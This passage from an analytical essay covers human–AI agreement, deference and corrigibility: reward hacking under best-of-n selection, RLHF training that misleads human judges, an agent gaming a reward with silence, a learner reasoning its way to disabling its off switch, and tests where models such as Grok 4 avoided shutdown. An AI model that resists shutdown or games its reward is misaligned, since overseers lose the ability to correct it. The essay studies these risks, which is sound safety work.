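H(A | B) − L(A | B) = H(A and B)/H(B) − L(A and B)/L(B)

= [H(A and B) − L(A and B)]/H(B) + L(A | B) · [L(B) − H(B)]/H(B)

≤ ε/H(B) + ε/H(B) = 2ε/H(B).

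Both brackets lie between −ε and ε, so the same limit holds with the signs reversed. More careful algebra removes the factor of 2, but not the division by H(B).

With ε = 0.001, keeping the best tenth of texts gives a bound of 0.02. Keeping the best one in 10,000 gives a bound of 20, which is no constraint because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The damage can be that large. Suppose the generator's distribution matches the person's, except that one text in 1,000 is a falsehood more convincing than any honest text, and the person assigns almost no probability to texts of that kind. The person draws several texts and keeps the most convincing one.

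| Texts drawn | Bound for keeping the best 1 in that many | Chance that the chosen text is a convincing falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 99.995% |

Dominance doesn't prevent this, because it allows the learner to give a substantial probability to things the human considers practically impossible. A limit on how often the generator writes convincing falsehoods would help more. Choosing the best of n texts makes any kind of text at most n times as likely to be selected as it is in a single draw. If the generator wrote a convincing falsehood once in a billion texts, choosing the best of 10,000 would select one at most once in 100,000 times. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that the chance of finding a rare flaw in automatic scoring depends on the flaw's original probability and the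 number of draws.

In experiments with automatic scorers, choosing from more candidates can make the results worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as the scorer chose from more candidate answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that choosing from more candidate actions increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helped only modestly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

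Training a model to win approval can mislead human judges too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after training on a reward meant to reflect human approval. Their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on one question-answering task and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming. The training had selected for answers that seemed right to people, so seeming right became a worse guide to whether an answer was true.

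Johnston describes another failure that can occur even when ε is zero. Suppose almost every book persuades 1 percent of its readers, but one book in a million argues something obvious, such as that the sky is blue, and persuades everyone. If a book drawn at random persuades its reader, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is one of the obvious books. But if the person trains the generator with a large enough penalty for each failure to persuade, it will write only obvious books. Whether a reader agrees depends only partly on the text, and the training favours texts that always persuade over the far more common texts that sometimes do.

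### What an agent learns from its own actions

An agent's actions determine which evidence it sees. Leike analyzes this case using policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each history. A policy's value is the expected total future reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike shows that the values two sets of beliefs assign to a policy differ by at most the total variation distance between their forecasts of what will happen under it. If an agent's prior gives positive weight to its true environment, those forecasts merge along the path the agent takes, so the agent learns the true value of its own policy. By the same bound, a human and a learner whose forecasts merge under a policy also come to agree about its value, provided they count the same rewards.

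A learner and a human need not agree about policies that nobody tries. Suppose the learner gives every patient an old drug, and both come to expect that it cures 60 percent of patients. The human thinks a new drug would cure 30 percent and the learner thinks 55 percent, while the true rate is 80 percent. Both prefer the old drug, so nobody takes the new one. After a million patients, their forecasts of what they will see are the same, but their estimates for the new drug are still 25 points apart, and both are too low.

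This is the limiting case of the selection bound. If the learner gave the new drug to one in 10,000 patients, chosen at random, B would be the event that a patient gets it, and with ε = 0.001 the bound would again be 20. If no patient ever gets it, H(B) is zero and there is no bound. When someone then changes the learner's policy, the agreement reached under the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one.

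Exploring would teach both of them about the new drug, but Leike points out that it gives up reward and can lead an agent into traps it can't recover from. Johnston concedes that people learn what they like mostly by observing, which doesn't tell them what an AI's interventions would cause.

### Imitation that asks for help

A learner can avoid dangerous experiments by working out what a person would do and doing that. It is then trying to learn J, the process that produces the person's choices, rather than H. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator for a world that never restarts after a mistake.

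The imitator starts with a list of models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights after each choice the person makes. At each step it uses only the leading models, which are those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the model itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator defers to the person by asking them to choose.

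Suppose there are two leading models. One gives turning left a probability of 0.7 and turning right 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. With two models, the probability of asking equals the total variation distance between their forecasts of the person's next action. If any leading model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking.

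Let w be the prior weight of the correct model of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model always stays among the leading models. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the person would be to take it. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite, so the probability of asking shrinks towards zero.

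In one simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, around 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. With two possible actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the correct model stays in the leading group with 99 percent probability, and the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 · 10^19. An imitator that took one step a second could ask at every step for a hundred times the age of the universe and stay within that limit. Another theorem limits the probability of disasters that the person would have been very unlikely to cause. With these numbers, even for a single step, its limit is below 1 only for disasters the person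 would cause with a probability below about one in 10^1,500,000. But for disasters the person would never cause, the limit is zero as long as the correct model stays in the leading group, so the theory is most useful for these.

All of this assumes the correct model is on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong, and they leave approximate models to later work. An imitator also copies the person's mistakes, so if the person would serve the bread with the harmful preservative, the imitator will too.

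### Staying close to an imitator

Developers usually want a model to do more than imitate. When they post-train a base model to earn rewards, they often penalise it for moving too far from its original predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model to the base. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not prevent inhuman behaviour when the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

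One problem is that the divergence depends on direction. Learning makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but the imitator can still give a little probability to things the person would never do. If it does, an agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

The main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this probability. Suppose the imitator is a universal mixture over computable models of the person.

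1. For each model, the mixture contains a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in the record, and then pursues reward nearly optimally.
2. The variant's program is longer by only some number of bits, Δ, which covers a description of the reward, the event and a search for good actions.
3. Until the event occurs, the model and its variant make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the odds between them.
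4. When it occurs, at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight is therefore on nearly optimal pursuit of reward. An agent that switches to that behaviour has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it goes on.

If Δ is 100 bits, the agent's divergence is at most about 69 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action, which would look like close imitation.

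The bound doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More data can help only when simple events that had never happened before occur, so that the events still without precedent are more complex. But the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

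Limiting total variation distance instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence would be worse, even with a perfect imitation of the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under a total variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could give nearly 1 percent probability to a plan the person would never carry out. A Kullback–Leibler limit with a perfect imitation would forbid that plan, because the divergence would be infinite.

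To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral generated the student's replies and was also the base model. The agent received more reward the more positive the student's replies were, and its total divergence from the base model was capped at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those the base model assigned a high probability to further silence.

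With a limit of 10 nats, the agent still moved a long way towards silence. That limit allows a behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. In transcript comparisons, another language model chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's about 85 percent of the time. Choosing the best of 10,000 texts, as in the earlier example, would also satisfy the limit, because its divergence is at most 8.2 nats by the formula in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

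The experiment supports the claim that simple, inhuman behaviour can use up little of what such a limit allows. It doesn't support the claim that pursuing reward well is simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment was also small, and it used Mixtral, which isn't a Bayesian mixture. Cohen and colleagues analysed six trained agents after discarding a seventh that had learned too little.

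Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base. As long as the correct model is among its leading ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a learner that stays close to it stays at least as close to the person. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The restriction could also rule out good plans, such as a cure for a disease that people would recognise as a cure but that took steps no person would have thought of.

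The theorem is about adding a reward to an imitator, and it doesn't show that imitation alone is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

### When people move towards the machine

The human and the learner can also come to agree because the human's opinions change. The total variation distance between their beliefs can fall whichever of them changes, so a fall doesn't show that the learner has come to understand people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn from people again. They suggest that this loop could lock a population into false beliefs.

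In one model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each takes noisy measurements, and at every step the AI combines people's reported beliefs with its own and tells everyone the result. The AI multiplies each person's reported confidence by a trust factor λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. People's only mistake is to treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs.

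One trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the confidence they have expressed by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is less than 1, the echoed confidence fades, the measurements outweigh it and everyone learns the true number. If it is more than 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Chance errors in the early measurements then determine the final answer, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1. In all 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, the group became confident of a false value.

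This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because people who count their own opinions twice aren't conditioning correctly. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person may shrink as the group grows, so a larger population isn't necessarily closer to the threshold. If the AI gives the whole population a fixed total weight, adding users brings the group no closer to it.

They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted a language-model "authority" about contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. On all four topics, the agents' opinions clustered near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of such agents tend to converge on a particular opinion for each topic, usually after a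 single round, and that this is often the opinion the model gives without prompting. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each of 391 people with an agent given that person's profile and initial opinion, and found that the agents were poor at reproducing how people changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two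 were statistically significant. Something else could have changed on the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred.

Later work supports parts of the loop. In the experiment in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), most of the 266 participants debated controversial topics with a chatbot. The chatbot's stance changed more than theirs did, moving towards the person's. This fits the half of the loop in which a model returns people's own opinions to them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who communicate through an AI that slants their messages, and shows that the slant grows as they form opinions together.

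Studies of groups that mix people and AIs have less uniform results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one study in which interacting with AI amplified small biases in people's judgment, and another in which groups of AIs revising stories lost diversity while mixed groups kept a better balance. A third found preliminary signs that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks, though a population that settled on one false belief would also be less polarised.

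The chatbot in the debates adapted only within a conversation, and in the model of slanted messages the AI stays fixed. Neither includes the step that completes Qiu and colleagues' loop, in which developers retrain an AI on opinions it has already influenced. Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to test the whole loop, because they can run randomised experiments and follow users for longer.

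## When the learner should defer to human judgment

When a person and a learner still disagree after seeing the same evidence, one of them may have to defer to the other. In the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, people deferred too readily to a machine that repeated their own opinions. Does a learner that has considered everything the human has, and more, ever have a reason to defer to the human?

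### Reflection and Trust

To defer is to let another's judgment settle one's own belief or decision. The simplest way to make this precise is the Reflection principle, which tells you to adopt an expert's probabilities once you learn what they are. If Q is your probability measure and P is the expert's, whatever it turns out to be, then

Q(A | P = R) = R(A)

for every event A and every measure R that the expert might have.

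*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails for experts who are unsure that they deserve deference. Suppose you want to defer to the better of two forecasters, Ann and Ben, and think each is equally likely to be the better one. Ann is 80 percent sure that she is better, and Ben is 90 percent sure that he is. If you learn that the better forecaster's probabilities are Ann's, you know that Ann is better. But if you follow Reflection, you adopt all of Ann's probabilities, so you are only 80 percent sure that she is better.

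A popular fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Ann would then be certain too, so the conflict disappears. Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too weak. Suppose instead that Ann thinks Ben is 80 percent likely to be the better forecaster, and Ben thinks the same of Ann. You can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that the better forecaster, whoever it is, would bet on the wrong person.

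Under one proposal, you should defer to an expert when you would be at least as happy to base any decision on the expert's opinions as on your own. In the original example, suppose a bet pays 1 for naming the better forecaster and loses 1 for naming the worse. You would break even on average, but the better forecaster would always win, so you should let them place the bet even though they have doubts about themselves.

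Dorst and colleagues proved that this preference is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, write it as

E_Q[X | E_P(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. When you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t as well. Moving from Ann's 80 percent to certainty satisfies this condition, although it violates Reflection. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

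### Trust about one subject

Few people deserve trust about everything. We can limit the condition to one subject by requiring it only for quantities that depend on that subject, and for upper as well as lower thresholds. *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice, with this record:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | Always |
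| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% of the time |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% of the time |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | Never |

Without a forecast, you would give rain a probability of 40 percent. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 72 cents. On your own, you would never buy it. Alice would buy it whenever her forecast was 75 or 100 percent, and would make an average of 1.2 cents a day. You should therefore let her decide, and the same is true at any other price. But you would do even better by hearing her forecast and deciding for yourself. You know that it rains only 70 percent of the time when she forecasts 75, so you would buy only when her forecast was 100 percent, and would make an average of 1.9 cents a day.

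In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) similarly argues that people who consult an AI more reliable than they are should add its output to their own reasons instead of replacing those reasons with it. Lange holds that they should normally defer to the AI, but not if the question lies outside its tested domain, it shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that it probably didn't take into account. The same exceptions make sense for a learner deciding whether to defer to a person.

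### What each expects to lose by deferring

In the coin example, neither party trusts the other about the coin. Both have seen every toss, so each can calculate the other's forecast and would learn nothing from hearing it. Each also expects its own forecasts to have the lowest log loss, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative.

But they expect to lose very different amounts by deferring. By the ln(1/c) bound, the human expects to lose at most 1.50 nats in total by using the learner's forecasts forever. If the coin's rate is 0.8, the learner expects to lose about 0.09 nats per toss indefinitely by using the human's forecasts. If four tosses in five land heads, the learner would lose more than 1.50 nats this way within 30 tosses. Averaged over the learner's nine rates, the long-run loss is about 0.11 nats per toss, so before the first toss the learner expects to lose about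 110 nats over a thousand tosses.

Dominance therefore gives the learner no reason to defer about facts. Judged by H, the human has no reason to defer either. But a person who suspects that H leaves something out can accept the 1.50 nats of loss to guard against a loss with no limit. The loss to accept can be much larger with a broader learner, and for the thousand-bit human and a universal learner, the limit is 693 nats. A small total loss also doesn't rule out a serious mistake on the most important forecast.

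### When the human has something to add

A more capable learner should sometimes defer to a human who has seen something it hasn't. Suppose the learner has read a patient's records and is 90 percent sure that a drug is safe for them, but a nurse has just seen the patient develop a rash. The learner should trust the nurse on this question. It would do even better to ask what the nurse saw and update on that, but deferring is still useful when there is no time to ask or when the nurse can't put into words what seemed wrong.

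Private evidence also complicates guarantees about shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent that learns a person's values will shut down when a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of them are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows whatever the person's request is based on. When these conditions hold, the agent could work out the right request for itself, so the result doesn't cover the nurse, whose evidence the learner lacks.

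Human responses partly determine what a response-dependent concept covers. Suppose a treatment is degrading only if patients would find it so. The learner then can't discover that all the patients are wrong, but it can still learn to predict their responses, sometimes better than they can themselves. Response-dependence determines whose responses matter, but it doesn't give the learner a reason to wait for them.

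### The off-switch game

A learner that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know the person's preferences. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the learner is the robot, and the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 · 10 = 6.

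| Learner's probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its proposed act could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot information about the act's value.

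If the judge can make mistakes, whether to defer depends on who is more likely to be wrong. If the learner thinks the act is good with probability p and the judge errs with probability e, acting is worth 10 · (2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10 · (p − e). A learner that favours acting therefore does better to defer exactly when e is less than 1 − p, the learner's probability that the act is bad. If the judge errs 5 percent of the time, deferring is better at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.99.

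Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A judge who errs 5 percent of the time when the act is worth +10 or −10 would err 43 percent of the time at stakes of 1, and 0.3 percent at stakes of 20. If the learner's beliefs about the act's value form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

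σ² · s − |μ| · q,

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the act rises with its value, and q is the probability that the person overrules the learner's best guess. More uncertainty favours deferring, and a strong opinion from the learner counts against it.

People don't always judge best when the stakes are highest, though it's convenient to assume they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The stakes are high, but the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

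### Fully updated deference

The learner in this game defers because it has something to learn from the person, so its reason to defer weakens as it gets better at predicting them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The Arbital entry of that name adds another option to the game, in which the AI avoids being switched off, learns what people want by observing them, and then acts on what it has learned.

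Suppose the learner is at p = 0.6 and the judge errs 5 percent of the time, so deferring is worth 5.5. The learner could instead study the person for a week, which lowers the value by 0.1, then decide for itself and err 1 percent of the time. That is worth 10 · (0.6 − 0.01) − 0.1 = 5.8. If the person might switch the learner off before the week ends, the learner has a reason to disable the switch today, while it is still very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their conclusion, noting that their result depends on the person's decision being the only source of information about the objective.

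None of this would be a problem if the learner always ended up with the right values. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person is not, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when it is the best one available. The person is better off as a result.

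This conclusion depends on the robot's model. In simulations where a person's preferences depended on ten features of each action, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too many features and others too few. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but still learned to do as well as possible. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. In the coin example, too, there is a limit to the harm from including unnecessary hypotheses but not to the harm from leaving out the true one.

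Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features the person cares about. The robot obeys its first ten orders, then checks for each one whether its own method would have led it to obey if that order had come first. Unless it would have obeyed almost every time, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a test leaves the robot exposed to every error the test wasn't designed to detect. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function. The error makes no difference half the time, but otherwise the robot treats a disaster worth −50 as a benefit. The resulting 5 percent chance of disaster lowers the expected value by 2.5. The best possible outcome is worth only 2, so no orders the person gives can make the expected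 total positive. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on request, the person can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route where the switch doesn't work, the expected value becomes negative again.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI whose prior allows only that people want the universe filled with paperclips or staples of some colour. When people try to switch it off, it concludes that it has chosen the wrong colour or the wrong object. It then finds out which colour they like and continues filling the universe.

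The same post reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. Russell replies that an AI could reach such a conclusion only if its designers gave the true values a prior probability of zero. He says a reasonable prior would be broad, and the AI would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. He adds that an AI whose values were 0.1 percent wrong might still serve people far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the resources needed to gather it, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks that by then, any rule anyone can now write down would have settled on values far from human ones.

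Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Russell's condition resembles absolute continuity, since both forbid giving probability zero to what turns out to be true. That is enough for forecasts but not for values, because a learner can give the right account of human values a positive probability and still find that a wrong one fits people's behaviour equally well, as with the two readings of "harmful". Russell's reply therefore doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry, although Yudkowsky's claim about every rule anyone can write down is much stronger than this argument supports.

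### Can the uncertainty last?

The Arbital entry argues that trying to keep the learner uncertain forever won't keep it deferring. If people's behaviour reveals what they value, the learner can study it and eventually stop deferring. Otherwise, their use of the off switch tells the learner nothing about their values either. At p = 0.6, deferring to someone who decides by tossing a coin is worth 1, while acting at once is worth 2. The learner averages over any uncertainty that no observation can reduce, and then acts as if its values were fixed.

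People's circumstances and preferences keep changing, so the learner may always have something left to learn. The imitator that asks for help also becomes less likely to ask as it learns. Deference lasts only if the learner's chance of being wrong stays above the judge's error rate, which becomes less likely as the learner improves. Designers could exaggerate the learner's uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that past a certain point this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

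Another proposal is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Adding a dollar to one of two equally good options makes it better than the other, but this may not be true if the options are incomparable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports a theorem by Elliott Thornley that shows why incomplete preferences could help. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two.

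Such an agent may not be very useful, since Thornley also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance, and that it isn't yet clear whether the danger justifies that loss. He also gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something nasty but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

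People's own preferences may be incomplete too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. Suppose one choice in ten is of this kind and the person picks at random. A learner that assumes complete preferences would count about half of those choices as mistakes, giving the person an apparent error rate of 5 percent. In the off-switch example, the learner would then stop deferring once p rises above 0.95. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove these apparent errors, but not real ones.

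### Deference as a constraint

Designers can also require the learner to defer even when it doesn't expect to benefit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. For example, if task payoffs run from −10 to 10, and the agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for not waiting, a weight above 10 on that score outweighs any difference in task payoff. At p = 0.99, this agent waits for the judge who errs 5 percent of the time and accepts an expected task payoff of 9.4 instead of 9.8.

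The learner expects to lose 0.4 by waiting, but its designers may expect to gain. Suppose they think the learner may have faulty values that make it confident about a bad act. If it does, acting at once would be worth −10, while deferring would be worth −0.5 because the judge would mistakenly allow the act 5 percent of the time. If the designers put the chance of this fault above about 4 percent, they should prefer a learner that waits. The main advantage of a constraint over an argument from uncertainty is that the designers don't have to convince the learner of this.

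Nayebi proves that his agent always waits in a one-step version of the off-switch game, and extends the result, with error bounds, to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. His agent's second goal addresses Carey's robot, which could avoid its off switch. But Nayebi also proves that an agent can obey perfectly and still do harm on average, or ignore its off switch and do good on average. His agent is guaranteed to do no harm on average only if people switch it off whenever stopping looks better on the information they have, and if shutting down at the start does no harm on average. A person who doesn't know about the preservative would let the agent serve the bread.

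Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown instructions absolute priority. They make the agent's preference depend on the instruction, as with Thorstad's dog, and treat disobedience as infinitely worse than any failure at the task. They acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from examples of human choices.

In experiments with language models, a written instruction doesn't always create such a priority. Thorstad describes a test in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Instructing them to comply lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it 2 percent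 of the time. In a separate test of three leading models, explaining how to shut down eliminated the resistance. Confusion about conflicting instructions probably explains much of this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that understands a request to shut down and expects to do better by ignoring it.

### Authority over one's own life

A learner might also defer because some decisions belong to the person, however well the learner can predict them. A surgeon who is 99 percent sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient's actual consent, not the surgeon's prediction of it, makes the operation permissible.

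In the off-switch example, suppose that acting without permission makes the outcome worse by 1. At p = 0.99, acting at once is then worth 8.8 and deferring to the imperfect judge is worth 9.4. The learner has a reason to ask even if it can learn nothing from the answer, so full updating doesn't remove that reason. But the learner has this reason only if it already cares about permission, which is another normative assumption it couldn't get from predicting behaviour alone.

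This authority doesn't extend to facts. A learner that respects it should explain the risk to de Font-Reaulx's misinformed smoker and then leave the decision to the smoker, without adopting the smoker's belief that smoking is safe. Similarly, a person can decide whether to eat the bread with the preservative, but has no authority over whether the preservative damages the liver or whether to serve the bread to others without telling them. When a decision affects many people who disagree, the principle doesn't settle whose permission the learner needs.

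### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People also have to decide when to let the learner act without asking. Herrmann and colleagues analyse this choice for a person who is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its values. They prove that the person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead them to share its preferences between actions, a condition few people could be confident that any AI meets.

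Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and a person can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Or the person could let an agent decide after it learns one amount that isn't in the box. If the agent shared the person's values, this information would raise the average to 2.33. But suppose the agent overvalues opening the box by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half. The average is then 1.92, so the misalignment slightly outweighs the benefit of the extra information. With a somewhat smaller bias, the person should let the agent decide.

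An agent may also have opportunities that the person lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its "reach". Suppose a person faces one of three boxes at random, opens it only if its average payoff isn't negative, and makes 0.67 on average. An agent with the same beliefs and values has access to two more boxes, both good, and makes 1.90 on average. The person should use the agent even if it keeps 1 for itself each time, because that still leaves them 0.90. Greater reach can also make things worse, because a capable AI may get into high-stakes situations that the person would never have faced.

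These calculations use the person's own probabilities, so someone with a narrow prior can misjudge when to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people learn when to delegate by trying it sometimes and comparing the results. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise, because a person can't learn by trial and error from a mistake they can make only once.

### The cost of reaching agreement

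Instead of deferring, the human and the learner could talk until they agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how long this could take. Two parties want their estimates of some quantity to be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they start with the same prior, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however many states the world could be in. If they start with different priors, Nayebi's bound is on the order of

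D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states.

The extra D comes from the first stage of the procedure. The parties take turns announcing their estimates. While they disagree, at least one of them can keep ruling out states that don't fit what the other has said. In the worst case, they need on the order of D messages before their remaining beliefs are consistent with some common prior. They can then adopt that prior and use the faster method.

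Suppose a situation has 30 yes-or-no features, so D is about a billion, and ε and δ are both 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, parties with a common prior need about 1,000 messages, while those with different priors may need about a billion. Both figures assume that the parties reason perfectly and each knows what the other could have observed. Nayebi shows that limited computing power and noisy messages can make the effort needed to agree grow exponentially.

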